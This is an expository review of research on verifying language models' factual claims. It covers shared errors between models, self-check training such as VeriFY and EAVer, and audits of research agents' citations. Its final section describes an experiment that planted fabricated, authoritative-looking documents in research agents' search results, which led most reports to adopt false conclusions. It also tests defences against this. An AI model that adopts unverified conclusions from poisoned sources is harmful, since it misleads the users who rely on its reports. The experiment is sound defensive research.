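In another experiment, Jin and colleagues asked five models whether a marked region was left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it, and in some cases supplied one of the region's coordinates. The models were correct in 57% of cases when they had the coordinate that settled the question, 44% when they had the other coordinate and 48% when they had neither. A retrieved passage may likewise help a model check a claim only if it settles that claim.

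### Using a different model as the checker

A different model may not share the draft's errors. In a closed-book check, it repeats an error only if it also gets the fact wrong and gives the same wrong answer. If the checker is wrong on half of the facts that the first model got wrong, and 60% of those answers match the first model's, it repeats 30% of the errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

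More recent results also show shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to shared errors, though weaker models could also have outvoted the best one.

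Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the problem, since they offer every model the same tempting wrong answers. Tan and colleagues used open questions and found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for Llama 3.1 70B. That figure is low partly because it counts only cases where the second model gave the same wrong answer every time. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of the programming language Rust, models had no list of options, but 55% of their hallucinations about code modules appeared in more than one model, compared with 25% for other kinds of hallucination in the code.

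Some measures count only whether two models fail on the same question. By this standard, *HalluScore* (2026) found overlaps of 62–67% between models of the same family, such as Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35%, partly because it made fewer errors. Two models that fail on the same question may still give different wrong answers, and comparing their answers would then reveal a problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a designer needs, sampling five answers from each model and counting the pairs in which both are wrong in the same way.

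Models also disagree often. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that two models gave different answers to 16% to 76% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, depending on the pair. In many of these disagreements, one model is probably right and the other wrong, and a second model is most useful as a checker in those cases.

The checker's accuracy also matters. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared errors as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. A weak checker from another company could therefore remove true claims from a good draft while passing the errors that both models share.

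## Training experiments: teaching a model to check its facts

Training can make a model decline to answer many trivia questions it would otherwise get wrong. In a 2026 study, eight small models trained on examples of self-checking gave about 60% fewer wrong answers and 6% fewer right ones. For long answers, researchers have trained models to judge claims and to leave out doubtful ones, but these experiments did not train a model to correct its own finished draft.

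### VeriFY's training examples

Chain-of-verification relies on prompts alone. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, instead fine-tune a model on worked examples of checking, which means that they continue its training on a chosen set of texts. They call the method VeriFY. Each example, or trace, starts from a TriviaQA question, such as who was president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared:

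1. The model gives an initial answer, Dwight D. Eisenhower.
2. Gemma 3 27B writes a verification question, in this case which US leader held office in the year the strip began.
3. The model answers this question without seeing its initial answer, and says Harry S. Truman.
4. The model sees the verification question and its answer, and answers the original question again. It says Truman.
5. Gemma 3 27B judges whether the two answers to the original question are consistent. They are not, so the trace ends with a refusal to answer.

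Truman was the right answer, so training on this trace teaches the model to decline even though it has found the correct name. Declining is often sensible, since only about a third of the trivia answers Gemma changed were right in tests by Kumaran and colleagues.

The model being trained writes all the answers in the training traces, so the traces reflect its own knowledge. Gemma 3 27B writes the verification question and the judgment, and is given the reference answer for both. After training, the model writes the whole trace without the reference answer. It does this in one pass, so its initial answer is in the context when it answers the verification question.

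Altinisik and colleagues keep a trace only if the second answer agreed with a correct initial answer or differed from a wrong one. They discard traces in which the model repeats its error, so the training data contains no examples of the model declining to answer after repeating an error.

### Masking the false answers

Training on a text normally makes every word of it more likely. Without a safeguard, the *Peanuts* trace would teach the model to name Eisenhower as well as to check the answer. VeriFY therefore leaves false answers out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. In the version called minimal masking, the loss is

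$$L = -\sum_{j:\,H_j=0}\ \sum_{t \in s_j} \log p(t \mid \text{question and earlier text})$$

where $s_j$ is a stage of the trace, *t* is a token in it, and $H_j$ is 1 if the stage contains a false answer and 0 otherwise. The false answer stays in the context, so the model learns how to respond to it without learning to write it. In the *Peanuts* trace, only the first stage drops out of the loss. The consistency judgment still mentions Eisenhower, but only as the answer given earlier.

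In a stricter version, span masking, the model learns only from the text after the last false answer. If the second answer to the original question is also false, that text is just the judgment and the refusal.

### Fewer wrong answers, and some right ones lost

The eight models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 2 to 12 billion parameters. Altinisik and colleagues compared VeriFY with two other methods. Knowledge probing trains a model to say "I don't know" to every question it got wrong. Self-consistency needs no training. The model answers the question several more times and declines to answer if fewer than half of the new answers support the first. The table gives averages over the eight models on TriviaQA, calculated from the published results.

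| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 66.9% | 29.7% | 3.4% |
| Knowledge probing | 53.2% | 8.6% | 38.2% |
| Self-consistency | 51.2% | 9.5% | 39.3% |
| VeriFY, no masking | 59.4% | 10.2% | 30.4% |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 62.7% | 12.0% | 25.3% |
| VeriFY, span masking | 63.0% | 12.4% | 24.6% |

With masking, VeriFY cut wrong answers by 32% to 76%, depending on the model and the type of masking. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 9.7–53.3%, which does not match its TriviaQA table.) Right answers fell by 1.1 to 6.2 percentage points. Knowledge probing gave 3.4 points fewer wrong answers than minimal masking, but also 9.5 points fewer right answers.

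The self-consistency average is misleading because the smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge whether their own answers agreed. Qwen2.5 3B got only 14.8% right with this method. On Gemma 2 9B, self-consistency came much closer to VeriFY. It got 74.0% right and 11.3% wrong, while VeriFY with minimal masking got 74.3% right and 9.7% wrong.

Masking mainly preserved right answers. Five of the eight models gave more wrong answers with minimal masking than with none, because they declined to answer less often. With minimal masking, Llama 3.2 3B's right answers rose from 60.5% to 62.3% and its wrong answers fell from 14.9% to 12.4%, which is the clearest sign that masking also stops a model from learning false statements.

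The benefit was less reliable on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. Minimal masking roughly halved the share of questions that Gemma 2 9B answered wrongly, from 46.7% to 23.7%, but 44% of the answers the model still gave were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's share barely changed, falling from 32.4% to 30.2%.

Training a model on another model's traces often failed to teach it when to decline. Gemma 2 9B declined 16% of TriviaQA questions after training on its own traces with minimal masking, but only 1.5% after training on traces from Qwen2.5 7B. Traces from the smaller Gemma 2 2B worked well for Gemma 2 9B, but traces from Gemma 2 9B mostly failed for Gemma 2 2B. One likely reason is that a larger model's traces show confident answers to questions the smaller model can't answer.

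Altinisik and colleagues also tested nine kinds of verification question. Rewording the original question gave the best balance between avoiding errors and keeping correct answers, though all nine scored within three points of each other. Some of the others repeat the assumption in the initial answer, for example by asking where Parliament would be if Toronto were the capital of Canada.

### Is training better than prompting?

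The study does not directly compare its method with chain-of-verification or any similar prompted check. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that models must learn during training to handle uncertainty, but the prompts they tested inserted an unrelated trivia question and its answer before the model replied. This tests whether a distraction helps rather than whether checking does.

A comparison across studies suggests that training helps. When Kumaran and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 27B to judge its own TriviaQA answers, it accepted 68% of the wrong ones and rejected 2% of the right ones. After training with minimal masking, Gemma 3 12B accepted about 38% of its wrong answers and rejected about 8% of its right ones, counting refusals as rejections. Training improved the ratio of right to wrong answers among those accepted by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 1.4 for the prompted check. The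 comparison is approximate because the models differ in size and training can also change the answers themselves.

It is unclear how much of VeriFY's gain comes from training the model to write out a check. Knowledge probing teaches a model to refuse without writing a check, and it loses more correct answers than VeriFY does. But it also trains on different examples, including the repeated errors that VeriFY discards. Training on VeriFY's selected questions with the verification stages removed would separate the effect of the check from the effect of the examples.

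All of these tests used short factual questions, where a model that declines gives no answer at all. In a long answer, the model has to decide separately about each claim.

### Learning which claims to look up

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained models to judge the claims in a long answer and to decide when to search. EAVer returns a verdict on each claim but does not revise the answer. It works as follows:

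1. The model lists the claims and gives each one a subject and a confidence level. Claims about Einstein's birthplace, nationality and Nobel Prize would share the subject "Einstein".
2. If it has high confidence in every claim in a group, it judges them from memory.
3. If it has lower confidence in any of them, it searches for evidence on the group and writes a short summary of what it finds.
4. It judges every claim in the group using the summary, which stays in the context for later claims.

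Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model from Anthropic, wrote the 1,447 training examples. It had access to the correct verdict on every claim, but it had to run real searches and justify its verdicts without mentioning the ones provided. Software discarded examples that broke these rules.

The table compares EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B, with other checkers. Macro-F1 averages the F1 score for finding supported claims and the F1 score for finding unsupported ones. The first test resembles the training data. The second, FaStFact-Bench, comes from a different source and has human annotations.

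| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro-F1, first test | False acceptance, first test | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench | False acceptance, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | None | 49.5 | 89.2% | 54.3 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 65.1 | 68.8% | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 63.4 | 64.0% | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6 | 38.3% | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 73.4 | 41.6% | 74.1 | 35.9% |

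EAVer had the highest macro-F1 on both tests and used about one fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore, the most search-efficient of the earlier systems. It still accepted 36–42% of unsupported claims. Zheng and colleagues do not report a false rejection rate, so we can't tell how many true claims would be lost if a system deleted everything EAVer rejects.

The untrained Qwen3-8B had no search tool, so the comparison with it doesn't separate the effect of training from that of search. EAVer's prompt also states roughly how many claims the answer contains, which may help the model list them correctly. The answers came from existing test collections, so the results don't show how well a model would catch errors in its own drafts.

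Searching more often did not improve the verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues removed the confidence rule, searches on FaStFact-Bench rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per answer, while macro-F1 fell from 74.1 to 72.2. Removing the reusable summaries also led to more searches and raised false acceptance from 35.9% to 40.3%.

The confidence levels were only a rough guide to accuracy. On the first test, the final verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that searches for obscure names are precise, while searches for familiar subjects return pages that are easy to misread. For example, a page may say that Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922, and the model has to work out which year the claim refers to.

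An optional second round of training used pairs of examples that were identical except for their verdicts. About half of the pairs corrected false acceptances and half corrected false rejections, so the model could not do well by rejecting everything. In the version built on Qwen2.5-7B, this second round lowered the false acceptance rate on the first test from 38.5% to 34.2% and slightly raised macro-F1.

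### Leaving doubtful claims out of the answer

Luo and colleagues propose calibration-aware generation, a method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It tries to keep doubtful claims out of the answer from the start. The trained model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then bases its answer on the steps it labeled reliable. If it labeled the step that dates Ilona Varga's doctorate to 1931 as unreliable, the answer could leave out that date and still say that she studied in Vienna.

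To create the training examples, Luo and colleagues checked the claims in each reasoning step against search results. They labeled a step reliable if a large enough share of its claims had support. GPT-5 then rewrote each original answer using only the reliable steps, without adding facts. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%, so about a fifth of the claims in the rewritten answers still lacked support.

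The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over five sets of long-answer prompts. The reinforcement learning column gives the better of two methods that reward factual answers.

| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
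| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B also had a second round of training, in which a larger model guided their word choices.

The Qwen models' answers became 56–63% shorter, and the F1 score may not reflect all the information they lost. Recall stops rising once an answer reaches the expected number of supported claims, which is the median across all the models' responses. Suppose this number is 15. An answer with 30 claims, 20 of them supported, has a precision of 67%, full recall and an F1 score of 80. If training cuts it to 18 claims, 15 of them supported, the score rises to 91 even though the answer has five fewer supported claims. Still, Qwen3-8B's average F1 score of 70.6 means that its precision and recall each averaged at least 54%.

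Part of the gain comes from training on the filtered answers. For Qwen3-14B, filtered answers alone raised the average score by 2.3 points and labels alone by 0.5, while the two together raised it by 5.6. Luo and colleagues also switched some labels by hand. Answers grew longer when unreliable steps were labeled reliable and shorter when reliable steps were labeled unreliable. The model therefore uses the labels, though this test measured only length.

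On biographies, retrieval helped Qwen3-8B far more than training did. The model scored 39.9 with neither, 49.6 with training alone, 84.4 with retrieval alone and 88.2 with both. On FAVA, a set of varied factual questions, training helped slightly more than retrieval. Training raised the score from 71.2 to 75.1, while retrieval raised it to 73.2.

### When a program can mark the answers

Training a model to check answers requires many examples already marked right or wrong. In mathematics, a program can mark them by comparing each final answer with a reference. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used this method to train three Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning. Each model received a reward for correctly judging whether a solution was right. The models kept producing new solutions for the program to mark, so each model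 practiced on its current mistakes.

The table shows how accurately the models then judged solutions written by another model.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve problems | Trained to check solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training a model to check also helped it solve problems, but training it to solve problems did not reliably make it a better checker. Averaged over six tests, the models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, and they wrote shorter solutions.

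Long factual answers are harder to grade automatically. Luo and colleagues had to run a search for each claim and have a model judge it, and any wrong judgment becomes an error in the training data.

Chen and colleagues' training set had a gap similar to VeriFY's, even with automatic marking. They discarded problems on which all of a model's sampled solutions were wrong, because they expected little benefit from training on problems beyond its ability. This also removed any problem on which the model made the same mistake every time.

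## Observations of research agents and consumer products

A research agent is a program in which a language model plans searches, reads the pages it finds and writes a long report with citations. In audits of commercial research agents from 2025, citations supported between 41% and 86% of the claims in financial reports. In reports on a wider range of subjects, between 59% and 82% of the statements were correct. Some of these products may check their reports before delivering them, but auditors can't tell from the finished reports how much the checks help. Researchers can measure this in laboratory experiments by switching the check on and off. In two of these experiments from July 2026, checks after the draft made citations more reliable but lost some useful sources, and they removed only some of the false conclusions that came from misleading documents.

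### Checks that users and developers can switch on

Google added a double-check button to its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, in September 2023. When a user pressed it, the software searched the web for content related to the answer. It highlighted a statement in green if it found similar content, and in orange if it found different content or nothing relevant. It left any revision to the user.

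In September 2024, Microsoft announced a preview feature for developers, called groundedness correction, that also revised the text. The developer supplied source documents, and a model checked an answer for sentences that the documents did not support. The system then rewrote or removed those sentences.

Neither launch announcement appears to include false acceptance or false rejection rates. These descriptions apply to the features at launch, and the companies may have changed or withdrawn the features since.

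Checks inside research agents are harder to observe. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) lists verification as the last step in these agents' working cycle and notes that many agents have internal methods for keeping reports factual, but it does not describe those methods. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a product writes verification questions, searches again for each claim or only asks the model to reread its draft.

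### Financial reports and their citations

Haque and colleagues at JPMorganChase asked four research agents for reports on 25 large US companies, in two styles modeled on the work of two financial research firms. GPT-5 then extracted the claims, and GPT-4.1 compared each one with the page that the report cited for it. If the software couldn't read the page, GPT-4o searched for it.

The audit separates two kinds of failure. In one, the cited page does not contain the claim. In the other, the checker can't tell whether the source supports the claim because the link is dead, leads to a general page or shows content that keeps changing.

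| Agent | Report style | Supported by citation | Not in the cited page | Could not be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Firm A | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| | Firm B | 83.0% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity | Firm A | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| | Firm B | 81.0% | 17.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini | Firm A | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| | Firm B | 45.0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Grok | Firm A | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |
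| | Firm B | 40.6% | 45.7% | 13.7% |

According to the paper's discussion, 10–20% of claims can't be verified from their citations. That fits OpenAI's reports and one of Perplexity's two sets of reports, but the share ranges from 14% to 59% across all the agents and report styles. Gemini's share varied a lot with report style, mostly because far more of its links were impossible to check in the second style.

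One report stated that the UK's competition regulator had closed its investigation into Amazon's marketplace in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the closing date as 3 November. A retrieval-based check should easily catch this kind of error, because the correct date is in a timetable on the cited page.

In two other examples, the claim was true but the citation was bad. One report correctly put the price of Synopsys's takeover of Ansys at about $35 billion, but the URL it cited did not work, and a web archive had no record of it. Another report gave the right number of Amazon shares but cited an article that did not mention them. Both claims fail the audit, as does the earlier one, but only the earlier one would mislead a reader about the facts.

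Some reports also contained contradictions. One listed an assumed growth rate of 8% a year for a company's revenue, but its table implied 9.9%. Another stated that operating margins would settle at 32–34%, but then included forecasts of 35.1% and 35.3%. A system can check for such errors by comparing sections, without using a search engine. Haque and colleagues suspect that the agents research the sections in parallel and don't compare the results.

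Professional analysts' reports also contained many claims that a model couldn't confirm. These reports often lack citations, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 search the web for each claim. It confirmed 75.9% of the claims in Firm A's reports, judged 4.7% wrong and could not verify the rest. Some of the supposed errors came from rounding or conflicting sources. The results can't be compared directly with the agents' because the agents' reports were checked too differently.

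### Checking the statements with a new search

An audit can also search for evidence independently of a report's citations. In *DeepResearchEval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine commercial products the same 100 tasks and collected the resulting 900 reports between August and November 2025. Their checker, an agent built on GPT-5-mini, extracted statements about things such as numbers, dates, events and people. It searched for evidence on each one, whether or not the report cited a source for it, and labeled the statement right, wrong or unknown.

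The percentages for wrong and unknown statements below are calculated from the published averages. Qwen's don't add up to 100% because its published counts don't match its total.

| Product | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 61 | 58.9% | 14.8% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 60.7% | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| Grok 4 | 47 | 61.8% | 11.5% | 26.7% |
| Doubao | 81 | 69.5% | 9.2% | 21.3% |
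| Qwen3-235B | 37 | 72.4% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 76.2% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek | 25 | 76.4% | 7.2% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 76.6% | 4.8% | 18.6% |
| Manus | 58 | 82.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% |

For every product, the checker left more statements unsettled than it judged wrong. The share of right statements therefore understates accuracy if many of the unsettled ones are true. It also doesn't reflect differences in length. Gemini and DeepSeek had nearly the same share, but the average Gemini report contained about 67 right statements and 4 wrong ones, while the average DeepSeek report contained 19 right and 2 wrong.

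The checker made mistakes. Four experts judged 80 of the statements and agreed with it on 73%, counting wrong and unknown as one category. An expert working with GPT-5.2 then re-examined 20 disagreements and sided with the checker on 70%. This suggests the checker was often more thorough than the first experts, but the second review also relied on a language model and did not cover cases where the checker and the first experts had agreed. Differences of a few points between products are too small to justify ranking them.

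The two audits also rank the products differently. In the search audit by Wang and colleagues, Gemini came second of nine and Perplexity came last, but Perplexity's citations held up better than Gemini's in the financial reports. Differences in subjects and prompts may explain much of this, but the audits also measure different things. A true claim with a dead link fails a citation audit but can pass a search audit, while a claim copied faithfully from an unreliable page can pass a citation audit but fail a search audit.

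### Claims without a citation of their own

Writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence, so a citation audit has to decide what to do with the sentences in between. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, have a model look for earlier sentences that an uncited claim depends on, and test the claim against their sources. For a sentence $s_i$, the sources to check are

$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k)$$

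where $C(s_i)$ is the set of sources cited in the sentence itself and $R(s_i)$ is the set of earlier sentences it depends on.

In an example from *DEER*, a report cites a source for the claim that certain solar cells reached efficiencies above 45% in laboratories. The next sentence attributes the increase to layers of different materials but has no citation, so it inherits the first sentence's source and passes only if that source supports it. A later sentence, about panels that can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, has no earlier source to inherit, so the checker leaves it unverified. The checker of Wang and colleagues would search for evidence instead. A separate *DEER* score is meant to measure whether claims that need evidence have any.

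Han and colleagues tested the method on reports for 50 expert-level tasks. They combine several measures into a score for information integrity:

| Type of system | Information integrity, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Models without web search | 1.1–2.3 |
| Models with ordinary web search | 5.1–6.9 |
| Research agents | 5.9–7.0 |

The measure covers the quality and variety of the sources as well as the truth of the claims, so a score of 7 doesn't mean that 70% of the claims were true. Models without search score badly partly because they give the checker few usable sources.

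Research agents had little advantage over models with ordinary search. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.92 with ordinary search and 5.96 as a research agent, while Qwen3-235B's score rose from 5.10 to 6.44. The extra planning and writing stages of a research agent therefore don't reliably improve its use of sources.

The checking software was fairly accurate. In the chosen setup, it found about 91% of the claims that experts had marked in a sample. In a separate test of whether sources supported claims, its F1 score was 87.

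### Why an audit can't isolate a hidden check

Suppose that two products deliver reports in which 77% of the claims are correct. The first writes drafts of that quality and doesn't check them. The second writes drafts in which only 60% of the claims are correct, then deletes the claims that fail a check with a false acceptance rate of 40% and a false rejection rate of 10%. By the deletion formula, its precision rises to

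$$p' = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.4} \approx 0.77$$

An audit could give two products the same score even if one corrects many errors by checking its answers and the other has no such check. Comparing different products can't isolate the effect of the check, because they also differ in their models, search engines and prompts. Comparing two versions of one product has the same problem if the company changed anything besides the check.

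Auditors find only the errors that remain in the final answer. The wrong closing date for the Amazon investigation shows that no step in that product corrected it. The product may have had no check, may never have tested that claim, or may have tested it and accepted the wrong date.

To measure the effect of a check, researchers need both the draft from before the check and the final report, or a way to run the same agent without the check. They would also need to count the true claims that the check removed. These figures would also help researchers judge whether a check is worth the extra searches. Checking a Gemini report with 87 statements could take dozens of them, although EAVer needed about a fifth as many as an earlier system because it grouped related claims.

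### Repairing the reports of a small agent

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) describes a laboratory test of a research agent with open software. The agent was built around a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Its 63 tasks came from recent machine learning papers. Each paper's title and abstract became a research question, and the papers in its reference list counted as the correct sources. A fixed collection of 1,062 documents contained all of these sources, so any missing source was due to a failure of the search or the agent.

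The study uses three measures. Faithfulness is the share of cited claims that the cited source supports. Citation recall is the share of the right sources that the agent cites. Trustworthy coverage is the product of the two, so it is high only when the agent cites the right sources and represents them accurately.

#### Repairs after the draft

One test compared short drafts from a 4-billion-parameter model with three repaired versions. A separate verifier did the checking in the repair loop, so the test can't show whether the model would recognize its own errors.

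| Version | Faithfulness | Citation recall | Trustworthy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 43.7% | 38.5% | 0.168 |
| Unsupported claims deleted | 68.9% | 26.7% | 0.184 |
| Weak claims rewritten | 65.9% | 29.9% | 0.197 |
| Weak claims given new citations | 67.2% | 27.5% | 0.185 |

All three repairs made the remaining citations much more reliable, but they also removed between a fifth and a third of the correct sources the draft had cited. As in the experiment by Mulakkayala and colleagues, deletion gave the most faithful text, and rewriting kept more of the content.

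Chaganti concludes that no repair beat the draft on trustworthy coverage, but his table shows small gains, from 0.168 for the draft to between 0.184 and 0.197 after repair. He reports no significance test for this comparison, so the gains may be due to chance, but the figures don't show that repair was useless.

#### More source text and better sources

The main experiment varied the source text the model received before it wrote. It ran all 63 tasks eight times, once for each combination of four amounts of text per source and two kinds of sources. The agent received the right papers in four runs and had to use whatever its search found in the other four.

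| Characters shown per source | Faithfulness, right papers | Faithfulness, search results | Coverage, right papers | Coverage, search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36.7% | 44.6% | 0.225 | 0.179 |
| 800 | 51.3% | 55.4% | 0.309 | 0.216 |
| 1,200 | 52.4% | 57.2% | 0.301 | 0.219 |
| 1,500 | 58.0% | 58.1% | 0.328 | 0.222 |

More text made the citations more faithful with either kind of source, and most of the gain came from the first 400 extra characters. At 1,500 characters, faithfulness was almost the same whether or not the agent had the right papers. Scores from a second automatic judge also showed an improvement, but with a slightly larger gap between the two conditions (65% and 61%).

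Better sources mainly improved coverage. The search found only 43% of the right papers, and the agent cited over 90% of those, so citation recall stayed near 40% however much text the model received. A repair step that only edits existing citations can't add a paper the search missed.

Showing the model more text from each document before it wrote improved faithfulness without reducing citation recall, whereas the repairs reduced recall. The two experiments used reports of different lengths, so their gains aren't directly comparable. The extra text also came from further into each document, so the model may have benefited from reading past the abstract rather than from having more text.

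Even in the best runs, the judge found no support for about 42% of the cited claims. Between 51% and 64% of the sentences had no citation, and the faithfulness score excludes them. No humans checked the judges' decisions, and the study covers only one small model and one type of source.

### Misleading documents

A retrieval-based check can make a report worse if the search returns a convincing false page, as RARR's peach example showed. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how often research agents accept such pages. For each of 100 research tasks, they invented a conclusion and confirmed from authoritative sources that it was false. They then had DeepSeek-V4 Pro write documents supporting it, in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts, attributed to institutions of varying prestige.

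In one task, the question was how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false documents recommended an invented feature of a chemistry program, claiming that it improved accuracy by 17.3% and had been favorably reviewed in a leading journal.

The researchers inserted the documents into the search results of two open research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, without publishing them online. They ran each agent with three different models. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it only mentioned or rejected it.

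#### How often agents adopted the false conclusion

No report reached the false conclusion without the documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one document was available. More documents raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three.

These figures apply only when a relevant false document is available to the search, so they don't measure how often ordinary reports are wrong. In runs with up to three such documents, the agents retrieved at least one in 72% to 98% of tasks, depending on the agent and model. When they did, they adopted its conclusion 51% to 81% of the time.

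The presentation of documents affected adoption more than their position in the search results. Documents that looked like papers led to adoption in 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. Prestigious institutions raised the rate from 46.2% to 61.0%. Moving the documents from the end of the results to the beginning changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

Timing had the largest effect. When the false documents appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 85.5% when they appeared only in the last set of results before the agent wrote its report. Agents that saw the documents early may have found contrary evidence or lost track of them during further research. Searching once more just before delivering a report is therefore risky if the agent doesn't check the results.

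Zhu and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research by supplying the documents as local sources, with its normal web search switched on. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. With three documents from obscure institutions, the rate was 8%. An agent may reasonably give more weight to files that its user supplies, so these rates may not apply to pages it finds by itself.

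#### Identifying the documents and repairing the reports

Before the experiment, five models with web search judged whether each document was misleading. If any of the five accepted a document as real, the researchers had it rewritten and tested again. They kept only documents that all five rejected, so the models' unanimous verdict on the final set doesn't measure their accuracy. The researchers also report no test of how often the models would have flagged true documents.

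The three models that ran the research agents were among the five checkers. Each had rejected these documents when asked to judge them directly, yet often adopted their conclusions while writing a report. A model's ability to spot a false claim therefore offers little protection unless the agent's procedure makes the model check that claim.

The researchers then tried two defenses on DeerFlow. The first was an instruction at the start to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable sources confirmed it. In the second, an agent using the same model checked the finished report. It identified the claims that mattered to the conclusion, searched for evidence on each, corrected those the evidence contradicted, and qualified or removed those without enough support.

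| Defense | Reports adopting the false conclusion, range over three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before research | 37–57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The check after drafting lowered the rate for all three models, but by very different amounts. Intern-S1-Pro had the highest rate without any defense, and the check reduced it from 76% to 58%. Using both the check and the instruction gave 62%, slightly worse than either defense alone.

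One reason may be that the checker searched the same collection as the agent, which still contained the false documents, so it could find the document that had misled the agent and take it as confirmation. The experiment didn't test the checker on a clean collection, so it can't show how many of the remaining errors came from the documents and how many from the model's judgment.
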